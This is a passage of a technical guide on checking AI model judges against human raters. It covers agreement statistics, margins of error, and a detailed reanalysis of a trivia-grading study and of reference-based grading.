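The results on controls belong in a separate count, because such easy items would inflate the agreement figure. A few dozen controls are enough to rule out a serious problem. If a judge makes no mistakes on n controls, its true error rate on items of that kind is probably below 3/n, or 5% for 60 controls.

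### How many items to use

An agreement figure from a sample has a margin of error. For a 95% interval, the margin is approximately

> ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement and n is the number of items. If agreement is 90%, the margins are as follows.

| Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points |
| 100 | ±6 points |
| 200 | ±4 points |
| 400 | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points |

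Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With 50 items, an observed agreement of 90% is compatible with a true agreement from the low eighties to the high nineties. With 400, the range is 87% to 93%. Arize gives wider margins, ±10 points for 100 items and ±5 for 400, but those are for the worst case of 50% agreement. *Judge's Verdict* had a large enough sample for a margin of little more than one point.

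The formula assumes that the items are independent, but nine models' answers to the same question are not, because an ambiguous reference answer can make all nine hard to judge. In that case the team should estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times with replacement and measuring how much the figure varies. Each draw should take a whole question with all its answers.

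*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, September 2026) shows how little validation a model judge may get. The paper presents a steering method, which modifies a language model so that its output expresses a chosen concept or trait, and uses model judges to score the results. To check one judge, GPT-4o-mini, one postgraduate student scored 50 outputs using the same prompt as the judge. The two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the judge is "a reasonable proxy for human evaluation" in its setting.

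The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 50 outputs, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.53 to 0.82. Only one person rated the outputs, so we can't tell whether a second person would have matched the first about as well as the model did, at 0.70, or much better. Half of the outputs came from AxBench and half from another study's test, so the check didn't cover the paper's other two text benchmarks.

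Another problem is that Jafari and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that measures consistency and ignores any constant difference between the two scorers. A judge that scored every output exactly half a point too high would get a perfect 1.00. This is a realistic worry because, when three model judges scored the same outputs elsewhere in the paper, some were systematically more lenient than others.

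### The measures and what they hide

For yes/no grading, every measure of agreement between a judge and a rater is calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are answers that both mark correct, and true negatives (TN) are answers that both mark incorrect. False positives (FP) are answers that only the judge marks correct, and false negatives (FN) are answers that only the rater marks correct. N is the total number of answers, j is the share that the judge marks correct, and r is the share that the rater marks correct.

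| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, A | (TP + TN) / N | Agreement due to chance, and the direction of errors |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = jr + (1 − j)(1 − r) | The direction of errors |
| Scott's pi | (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = m² + (1 − m)² and m = (j + r)/2 | The direction of errors |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) | The direction of errors |
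| Score error | j − r, which equals (FP − FN) / N | Errors that cancel out |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of answering models | Any error that leaves the ranking unchanged |

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because both the raters and the judge give most items the same score. In SummEval, raters gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source article. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one judge, a Mistral model, gave the top mark to 97%. If both had assigned scores at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about 86% of the time. A useful check is to compare the judge with a baseline that gives every item the same score. On one dataset in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, this baseline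 matched the human label 60% of the time, while the three main language-model judges matched it between 39% and 55% of the time.

Scott's pi has the same scale as kappa and differs only in how it estimates C, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa uses the judge's and the rater's own label frequencies, whereas pi assumes that both have the same frequencies and uses their average. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa adjusts for differences in how often the judge and the rater say "correct", and those differences are part of what the comparison should detect. (Anyone copying the formula from their paper should use the appendix on kappa's problems, since a later appendix prints kappa's chance term under pi's name.)

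Pi and kappa are usually close. Pi's chance term is larger than kappa's by (j − r)²/2, half the square of the score error. A 10-point score error makes this difference only 0.005.

Both depend heavily on how common each verdict is. If agreement is 95% and the errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, pi is 0.90 when half of the answers are correct but 0.47 when 95% of them are. A threshold such as 0.8 therefore requires different levels of agreement on different datasets, so the write-up needs to include the label frequencies.

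Percent agreement and kappa also have to be computed on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that their best judge on MT-Bench agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Much of the gap probably arises because their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77.

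Krippendorff's alpha suits larger or messier designs because it allows any number of raters and missing labels. Its observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels on the same item, and its expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the square of the gap between them. With two raters and yes/no verdicts, alpha is almost identical to pi. Arize warns against adding the judge to the panel and calculating one alpha for everybody, because that does not compare the judge with the people.

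Rank correlation applies to the answering models' overall scores rather than to individual answers. In Thakur and colleagues' data, a string-matching program that accepts any reply containing a reference answer ranked the nine answering models in the same order as the raters did, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. This gives a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Yet the program scored every model between 10 and 22 points lower than the raters did, and it shrank GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the runner-up from almost eight points to two.

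### Two worked examples

In the first example, raters mark 90% of the answers correct, and a useless judge marks everything correct. Agreement is 90%, because the judge is wrong only on the tenth of the answers that the raters rejected. For Scott's pi, the average share marked correct is m = 0.95, so:

> C = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905
>
> pi = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Kappa is exactly 0. Both coefficients show that the judge does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The score error is +10 points, since the judge marks 100% of the answers correct and the raters mark 90% correct.

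In the second example, which is harder to diagnose, raters grade 400 answers and mark 240 of them correct. Two judges each disagree with the raters on 40 answers, but judge B's mistakes all go in the same direction.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 20 | 40 |
| False negatives | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Share marked correct (raters: 60%) | 60% | 70% |
| Scott's pi | 0.79 | 0.78 |
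| Score error | 0 | +10 points |

Judge A's score matches the raters' 60% exactly, while judge B's is 70%. Yet percent agreement is the same for both judges, and pi differs by only 0.01, far less than its margin of error of about ±0.06 with 400 answers.

If FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among N items, disagreement is (FP + FN)/N and score error is (FP − FN)/N. A judge with 90% agreement can therefore have a score error anywhere from −10 to +10 points. Correcting agreement for chance hardly helps, because the corrected figure still depends mainly on FP + FN. Any agreement figure should be reported with the signed score error, which is positive when the judge is lenient and negative when it is harsh.

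Lopsided errors are fairly common. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, the judge Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one rater on 80% of 102 claims. It accepted 14 claims that the rater had rejected and rejected only 6 that the rater had accepted, giving a score error of about +8 points on that balanced sample.

On graded scales, the score error is the judge's average score minus the raters' average, and rounding the raters' scores can distort it. In a set of learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the raters' average fell exactly halfway between two levels 47% of the time. Rounding these halves up put one judge 0.46 levels below the raters, while rounding them down removed the difference. It is better to use the unrounded averages, which gave an error of −0.23.

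*SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, reports several of these measures together. Its judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a security expert who had not seen the judges' scores, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 0.15 points. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert, by at most 0.15 points on average, because counting direction can only shrink the average difference. With only one expert, it is hard to say whether the judges or the expert had the unusual standard.

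A team comparing answering models should calculate the score error for each one separately, to check that the judge is equally lenient or harsh with all of them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that its judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not show that the judge treated the two families alike. If the difference is real, the judge would add 0.18 points to any lead GPT had over Claude.

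## A full example: grading trivia answers

Even on an easy task, a judge can agree closely with raters overall and still misjudge one answering model badly. The trivia study by Thakur and colleagues probably shows this most clearly. The three best judges agreed with raters nearly as often as a second rater would have, yet two of them scored one answering model about 8 points too high. A simple string-matching program, which made far more mistakes, ranked the answering models more accurately than any of the three.

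### The design

The 400 questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of about 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, each with a list of accepted short answers. Nine models answered all 400. Eight were Llama 2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B, where B stands for billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, each in a base version and a chat version. A base model only continues text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. The ninth was GPT-4 Turbo. Every prompt included five sample questions with answers, and the prompts for chat models also included an instruction to be concise.

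Eleven judges graded each of the resulting 3,600 answers with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". They ranged from Gemma 2B, a very small Google model, to GPT-4 Turbo, and included JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Two string-matching programs, exact match and "contains", graded the same answers. "Contains" accepts any reply that includes a reference answer.

The raters were graduate students in computer science. On average, they agreed with the majority of three 98.5% of the time, which corresponds to a Scott's pi of 0.96. The whole project took about 75 hours of people's time and cost $125 in OpenAI charges.

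The 0.96 is a slightly unfair yardstick for the judges, because it measures how well a rater agrees with the majority, while the study compared the judges with a single rater. When three raters split on a yes/no verdict, one of the three disagrees with the majority, but two of the three pairs of raters disagree with each other. Two raters therefore disagree 3% of the time, exactly twice as often as a rater disagrees with the majority. A 3% disagreement rate corresponds to a pi of about 0.92.

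### Agreement and scores

The table sets agreement beside score error, in percentage points. The rank correlations are averages over five random selections of six answering models.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score error | Range across the nine models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | +2.7 | +1 to +7.5 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | +1.4 | −0.5 to +8.25 | 0.94 |
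| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −1.2 | −4.25 to +2.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | +2.7 | −2.5 to +14 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | +4.6 | +2 to +7.25 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | +9.7 | +5.25 to +18.25 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +10.1 | +4.75 to +18.25 | 0.98 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | +4.8 | −8.5 to +10.5 | 0.95 |
| Contains | 0.64 | −14.8 | −21.5 to −10.25 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | +13.3 | +5.75 to +26.25 | 0.86 |
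| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | +15.2 | +6.25 to +24.5 | 0.94 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | −29.2 | −56.25 to −12.25 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | +2.1 | −15.5 to +17.25 | 0.71 |

Only three judges reached a pi in the high 0.80s, which here means raw agreement of about 95%, and the differences between them are too small to matter. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 Turbo clearly led Llama 3 70B, with a kappa of 0.84 against 0.79. This lead was gone in the revised version that Thakur and colleagues published at a workshop in July 2025. The switch from kappa to pi can't explain this, since the two coefficients are almost equal when scores are this close, so something else in the set-up probably changed.

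Thakur and colleagues write that the scores of well-aligned judges differed from the raters' by up to 5 points, but their figures include two larger errors. Llama 3 70B scored Llama 2 13B Chat 7.5 points too high, and Llama 3.1 70B scored it 8.25 points too high. Six of the eleven judges made their largest error on this model. Llama 2 13B Chat almost never gave a bare answer, since exact match accepted only one of its 400 replies, while raters accepted 226. Its wordiness may have made wrong answers harder to spot.

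Raw agreement does little to reveal such errors. Llama 3.1 8B's pi of 0.77 corresponds to roughly 90% agreement, averaged over the nine answering models, but the judge scored Llama 2 13B Chat 14 points too high. A score error can't exceed the share of verdicts on which judge and rater disagree, so agreement on that model was at most 86%, below the average.

### A model of leniency

All of the eleven judges except GPT-4 Turbo gave higher scores on average than the raters did. Thakur and colleagues model this leniency by assuming that a judge grades an answer properly with probability Pc. Otherwise it guesses, and marks the answer correct with probability P+ whether the answer is right or wrong.

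Let TPR be the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true positive rate) and TNR the share of wrong answers that it rejects (the true negative rate). A judge can accept a right answer by grading it properly or by a lucky guess, and the same goes for rejecting a wrong one:

> TPR = Pc + (1 − Pc)P+
>
> TNR = Pc + (1 − Pc)(1 − P+)

Adding the two lines gives TPR + TNR = 1 + Pc. The second line also rearranges to 1 − TNR = (1 − Pc)P+. Therefore:

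> Pc = TPR + TNR − 1
>
> P+ = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

A judge that accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a Pc of 0.78 and a P+ of 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91. This means it guesses on 22% of answers and marks about nine in ten of those correct. The study's estimates of P+ were 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.82 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B.

The same assumptions predict the score error. If s is the share of answers that are right and j the share that the judge marks correct, then:

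> j = Pc × s + (1 − Pc)P+
>
> score error = j − s = (1 − Pc)(P+ − s)

A judge therefore overrates an answering model only if its P+ is higher than the model's true score. A judge with a P+ of 0.69 overrates a model that gets 56% of questions right and underrates one that gets 92% right.

We can use this formula to check the published estimates against the published scores. For Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, it predicts average errors of +2.6 and +1.5 points, and the actual errors were +2.7 and +1.4. For JudgeLM, the published P+ of 0.19 implies an error of −16 points, but JudgeLM scored eight of the nine models higher than the raters did. A P+ of about 0.85 would fit the scores, so the 0.19 is probably a misprint. The estimates for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also imply much smaller errors than those in the table.

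The model is a convenient summary but doesn't explain how a judge reaches its verdicts. It converts two measured rates into two other numbers, so it fits any judge that does better than chance. Thakur and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between Pc and pi as validation, but both are calculated from the same four counts and would move together anyway. P+ is also unstable for accurate judges, which guess so rarely that a few verdicts can change it. If a judge's TPR and TNR are both 0.98, P+ is 0.50, but if TPR rises to 0.99, P+ rises to 0.67.

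Judges are lenient on some other tasks too. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted nearly all the feedback, right or wrong.

### Why a ranking can be right when the scores are wrong

Suppose a judge grades two answering models, X and Y, with the same Pc and P+ for both. The term (1 − Pc)P+ then adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference:

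> judge's gap between X and Y = Pc × true gap

The gap between the models' scores shrinks but keeps its sign, so the judge ranks the better model first even if its scores are far off. For instance, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol judge gave four models scores 0.9 to 2 points higher than the raters did, but ranked the models in the same order.

The contains program came close to meeting this condition. It missed many right answers because they used different wording, but it did so at a similar rate for every model, accepting between 70% and 82% as many answers as the raters did. Over all nine answering models, its rank correlation with the raters is 0.98, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B and 0.95 for Llama 3.1 70B. (At least one of the program's scores is suspect. Exact match accepted 59.5% of Mistral's base answers and contains only 57.25%,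 although any reply that equals a reference answer also contains it.)

A judge misranks the answering models when its scoring errors differ from one model to another. Gemma 2B overrated all four base models by 7.5 to 17.25 points. It underrated four of the five others, including GPT-4 Turbo, which it placed fourth. These errors largely cancelled out, so its average score error was only 2.1 points. Because exact match rejects any answer with extra words, it placed GPT-4 Turbo third.

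A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order. Human raters put the base version of Llama 2 7B ahead of Llama 2 13B Chat by 6 points, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two judges with the highest pi, put the chat model ahead by 2.75. The `contains` judge picked the right winner, as did Llama 2 7B when used as a judge, though its pi was 0.47.

Many of the other ranking errors mean little. The models that the raters ranked third, fourth and fifth scored 72.75%, 72.25% and 71.75%, so each was only two answers ahead of the next. Another 400 questions could easily have changed their order. The best and worst answering models were also fairly easy to tell apart, because 35 points separated them. Ranking models that were all within a few points of one another would be harder for a judge.

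A correct ranking is also not enough when a study needs to know the size of a difference. Thakur and colleagues used their data to ask whether chat training makes models lose knowledge. For Llama 2 13B, human raters scored the base version 16.25 points above the chat version. The gap was 55.75 points under exact match, 9.5 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 0.5 with Llama 3 8B. All four methods ranked the base version higher, but they would have led to very different conclusions about how much knowledge the chat version had lost.

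To see where the loss came from, the researchers manually reviewed 400 pairs of answers from Llama 2 70B. The chat version named a plausible but wrong person or thing much more often than the base version. When asked which British artist's works include "The First Real Target", the base version correctly named Peter Blake, but the chat version named Patrick Caulfield.

### Which wrong answers the judges accept

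The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 answers from the base Llama 2 7B model by type and counted how many wrong answers of each type GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rejected. The examples below are replies to a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Type of error | Example | Reported share | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo | Rejected by Llama 3 70B |
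|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | "Edward" and "Mary" without numerals | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few entities | Only four names | 2.47% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Too many entities | James I as a sixth name | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | "I do not know the answer" | 1.23% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both judges caught wrong names almost every time but accepted most incomplete answers. The figures for the last three types are rough because each type probably includes few answers. Their shares are consistent with counts of 10, 11 and 5 out of about 405 wrong answers, so GPT-4 Turbo's 20% in the last row would be one answer out of five.

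The shares add up to 130.6%, and the 37.3% for under-specified answers is probably a mistake. Some answers might have had two types of error, but 37.3% would still be hard to believe. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 66% of under-specified answers, so at that share it would have accepted at least 25% of all wrong answers. Its estimated Pc and P+ imply that it accepted only about 9%. A share of 6.7% would bring the column to exactly 100% and imply that the judge accepted about 8% of wrong answers, which is much closer. For Llama 3 70B, the printed share implies that it accepted at least 29% of wrong answers and the lower share implies at least 10%, compared with an estimated 12%. These comparisons are approximate because the estimates cover all nine answering models, while the error types cover only one.

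It is also doubtful that the judges were wrong to accept under-specified answers. The raters' guideline was to reject them, but only the two longer of the four prompts that the researchers tried on the judges included this instruction. The prompt they print for the main evaluation is one of the two short ones. Many people would accept "Edward, Mary and Elizabeth" in a quiz, so the judges may have applied a reasonable standard that differed from the raters'.

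*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite mismatch on legal questions. Raters accepted answers that were consistent with the reference answer but less specific, while the judge sometimes rejected them. The judge and raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which put its score about 10 points below the raters' score. In the leniency model, Pc was 0.82 and P+ was only 0.18. A judge may therefore be lenient in one study and harsh in another, depending partly on whether the instructions specify how complete an answer must be.

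### Longer prompts

The four prompts ranged from about 45 to 301 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The two shortest only asked for a verdict. The third had 245 tokens and added rules, and the longest included both rules and examples.

GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70B models from the Llama 3 family agreed with raters only slightly more when the prompt was longer. The rule on under-specified answers could be expected to help only slightly, because if their true share is near 6.7%, GPT-4 Turbo misjudges them in only one or two of every hundred answers. The weaker judges agreed with raters less when the prompt was longer.

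Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't follow many instructions at once. But two of the prompts also contain contradictory instructions, which could confuse a weak judge whatever the prompt's length. The longest prompt requires a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", but then allows "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" if the judge is unsure. The 245-token prompt first specifies "True" or "False" for evaluating answers, then "correct" or "incorrect".

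### Dummy answers and copied references

Some judges accepted wrong answers that any person would reject. In one set of tests, the researchers replaced every candidate answer with "Yes", "Sure" or a copy of the question. Judges mostly rejected the copied question, but several accepted "Yes" or "Sure" in many cases. Llama 2 70B did so especially often, although its pi of 0.69 on real answers was higher than that of five other judges. This fits its P+ of 0.99, meaning it nearly always said "correct" when it failed to grade properly.

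A possible explanation is that the judge fails to identify what to grade when a reply is irrelevant, and instead grades one of the reference answers in the prompt, which are correct. Thakur and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. One could test it by giving the judge "Yes" with a reference answer that is plainly wrong for the question. If the judge is grading the reference answer, it should then output "incorrect" more often.

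In another test, each candidate answer was a word-for-word copy of a reference answer. Many judges rejected some of these copies, even though a string comparison would have accepted all of them.

The order of the reference answers explains some failures of this kind. When the researchers shuffled the list into three orders, the larger judges usually kept their verdicts, while most of the smaller ones changed theirs more often. Judges were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference answer came early in the list. Llama 2 7B gave different verdicts on "Granite City" as a nickname for Aberdeen depending on where that name appeared in the list. Small judges also sometimes ignored the list and relied on information from their training.

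### How far the results reach

The experiment covers short English trivia questions from one dataset, and six of the nine answering models are versions of Llama 2. The human agreement figures come from two models' answers, those of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. They don't cover Llama 2 13B Chat, whose answers were hardest for the judges to grade. Some of the judges' apparent error on that model could be due to mistakes by the one rater who graded each answer.

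The reference answers can also be flawed. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found TriviaQA questions that nobody can grade fairly. One asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its list of accepted answers includes the garbled "(Wild) at". If a rater follows such a list strictly and a judge accepts "wild cats", the judge's sensible verdict counts as an error.

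Newer models have superseded all the judges in the study. GPT-4 Turbo appears in OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026, and OpenAI will shut down the later GPT-4o in January 2027. The agreement figures therefore describe what 2024 models could do. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge matched the majority of five raters on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers. But all 100 answers came from a single small model, so that check could not show whether the judge applies the same standard to answers from different models.

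*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed studies that use automated judges to decide whether answers are correct, and found that researchers rarely check those judges against human raters.

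## Grading with and without a reference answer

Every judge in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study had a list of accepted answers in its prompt. To grade a reply to "Which river flows through Vienna?", such a judge only has to recognize that "Vienna lies on the Danube" gives the same answer as "the Danube". Without the list, it would have to know the answer itself. Both tasks are objective, but they require different abilities, so a judge that excels with a list may still grade poorly without one.

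*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as having a set of right answers. A judge without a reference has to decide whether a reply belongs to that set, which the paper calls verification. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether the reply means the same as one known member of the set, which the paper calls answer matching.

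Checking whether an answer matches the reference and checking whether it is correct lead to the same verdict only if all the correct answers mean the same thing. They do for "Which river flows through Vienna?" but not for "Name a river that flows through Germany". If the reference answer to the second question is "the Rhine", a judge that perfectly matches answers to the reference will reject "the Elbe", even though it is correct.

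### What a reference adds

Chandak and colleagues compared grading with and without reference answers on the same set of responses. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A program that recognises equivalent expressions determined which answers were correct. DeepSeek v3, a much larger model, then graded the answers. Its agreement with the program, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.98 with the references and 0.72 without them. A judge about 400 times smaller reached 0.97 with the references, so having the right answer mattered far more than the size of the judge.

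This standard slightly favours matching, because the program also compares each answer with the reference. If a reference were wrong, the program and a matching judge would reach the same wrong verdict. But the pattern was similar on two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where people graded the answers. Recent judges with a reference agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but the judges agreed poorly with the raters when they had no reference.

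A judge can match an answer against a reference without knowing the answer itself, which explains why small models can do it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could correctly grade answers to questions they had got wrong, provided they had the reference.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared giving the judge a reference answer with giving it background knowledge about the question. The table gives balanced accuracy on 500 items. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, so guessing would score 0.5.

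| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 |
| Background knowledge | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

Giving the judge both the reference and background knowledge raised the middle figure by 0.051, to about 0.90, so the background knowledge added nothing beyond the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is artificial, because the right answers in this test repeated the reference and were easy to recognise, whereas right answers in real use vary more in wording. The judge wrongly rejected only 4.4% of the right answers, which, combined with the balanced accuracy, implies that it caught about 88% of the wrong ones.

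A reference can also do harm. In another experiment, on 310 summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that judges marked correct sentences as wrong more often when they had a reference summary. The evidence is weak, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and p = 0.133). Still, a plausible explanation is that a good summary can include true points that the reference leaves out.

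Chandak and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the task is to draw a network of points and lines that contains a loop. Checking a drawing for a loop is easy, but comparing it with a reference answer means deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which can be hard. They present this as a computational difficulty. A more basic problem is that even a perfect comparison would reject right answers, because two networks can both contain a loop without having the same structure.

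### How closely judges match raters when both have the reference

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human raters. The judge graded short answers to questions from five datasets. For each dataset and each of two answering models, the team drew 20 answers that the judge had marked correct and 20 that it had marked incorrect, 400 in all. Two raters from the team then compared these answers with the references without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.95 between the two raters, 0.97 between the judge and one rater, and 0.93 between the judge and the other.

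The verdicts are yes or no, so whenever the three disagree, one differs from the other two. The published agreement rates are enough to work out which one.

| Who disagreed with the other two | All 400 answers | 80 answers from HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 5 | 1 |
| Rater 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 10 | 6 |

The judge contradicted both raters on only 5 of 400 answers. Six of the 10 disagreements between the raters were on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that ambiguous references caused these disagreements, but they infer this from the agreement rates and do not report examining the six answers. The rates would be the same if the second rater had applied a different standard to that dataset.

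The check also found no sign that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured its own answers. It was one of the two answering models, and it agreed with the raters about equally well on both. Because the sample was balanced by the judge's verdicts, the overall rates need reweighting before they apply to real use. Both answering models got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, so "incorrect" verdicts are far rarer in practice than in the sample.

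Judges can also agree with raters almost as often as raters agree with one another when answers earn partial credit. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turned a detective board game into a reasoning test and scored answers from 0 to 3 against the game's own solutions. The five raters matched one another's scores 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched a rater's score 87.4% of the time. The root-mean-square difference was also similar, at 0.41 points between the judge and a rater and 0.40 between two raters.

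The 87.4% agreement is probably slightly too high, because Leelawat and Griffin chose the best of five prompts using the same answers on which they reported agreement. The five prompts scored between 85.2% and 87.4%. They also wrote those answers themselves, and answers from real players and models might be harder to grade.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, are less satisfied with the state of the field. They argue that objective judging against known answers "has yet to reach maturity". To show where it fails, they collected more than 1.3 million replies from over 50 models and filtered them in stages:

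1. Three sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5, graded each reply. The researchers discarded replies on which all three agreed.
2. DeepSeek v3 graded the remaining replies with several different prompts. Replies on which it agreed with itself became training data.
3. People labelled what was left, and most of the valuable cases went into the test set.

The test set therefore consists of hard cases and can't show how often judges fail on ordinary ones. The first stage also removes any reply on which all three models made the same mistake, so the set probably understates errors that judges share.

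Liu and colleagues found more than 30 recurring types of error, many of which arise because the reference doesn't contain everything the judge needs. If a question asks for an expression in its simplest form, a judge should reject an unsimplified answer even if it is mathematically equal to the reference. If a reference lists several valid answers, any one of them may be enough, and a judge that requires all of them is then too strict.

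Liu and colleagues also added a third verdict, "invalid", for about 7% of the test set. It covers replies that break off or repeat endlessly, and questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. With only two verdicts, a judge has to count such cases unfairly for or against the answering model.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

In Chauhan and colleagues' check, the raters used the same references as the judge. If a reference omits a correct answer, the raters and the judge will both reject that answer, so they will agree even though both are wrong. Raters can find such faults only if they work without the references.

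In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had answers from EVOUNA regraded without the references. EVOUNA is a public dataset that labels answers from five systems as correct or incorrect, depending on whether they agree with a list of reference answers. Two raters saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA labels incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it labels correct were wrong.

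These gaps also affect model judges. On 26 answers that the raters accepted but that were wrong according to the references, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that also had facts from Wikipedia gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

Adding judges doesn't help if they all use the same faulty reference. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, takes the median score of three judges from different developers. This limits the influence of one unusually harsh or generous judge. But all three compare each essay with the same model solution, so if the solution omits a sound legal argument, all three may mark the argument down.

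Incomplete references lower the scores of strong answering models most. If the references miss a tenth of all right answers and the judge makes no matching errors, a model that is always right loses 10 points and scores 90%, while a model that is right half the time loses 5 points and scores 45%. The gaps can also change the ranking if they affect some models more than others, for instance when a reference is out of date and only the newer models give the current answer.

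These faults can change a study's conclusion. Feng, Zhang and Chen compared ways of adjusting the probabilities that models give for their answers being right. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On 141 answers, the adjusted probabilities scored 0.239 better than the original ones when the labels came from exact string matching, but 0.103 worse when they came from raters. On a fresh set of questions, the difference under the raters' labels was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. Model judges given the same references did better than string matching, and their labels favored the same method as the raters' labels on the 141 answers as a whole.

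People also find it harder to grade without a reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen's two raters disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and their kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.95 for Chauhan and colleagues' raters. The comparison is rough because the 400 answers deliberately included every answer on which the automatic graders disagreed. Still, it suggests that grading short factual answers is a simple objective task mainly when raters have a good reference.

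Feng, Zhang and Chen's remedy is a judge that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a short note of relevant facts. A model writes the note from Wikipedia without seeing the answer, so the answer can't influence which facts the note contains. On new answers, this judge's error rates on right and wrong answers averaged 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that had only the references. The gain came entirely from answers that didn't match a reference. The reference-only judge was more accurate on answers that did match, and it cost about a quarter as much.

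Judges can also rely so heavily on supplied material that they miss other evidence they were given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges detect when an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. The judges received the title, date and abstract of both standards. In some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements, which serves much the same purpose as a reference answer. With a correct record, each of the four judges detected at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations.

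The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

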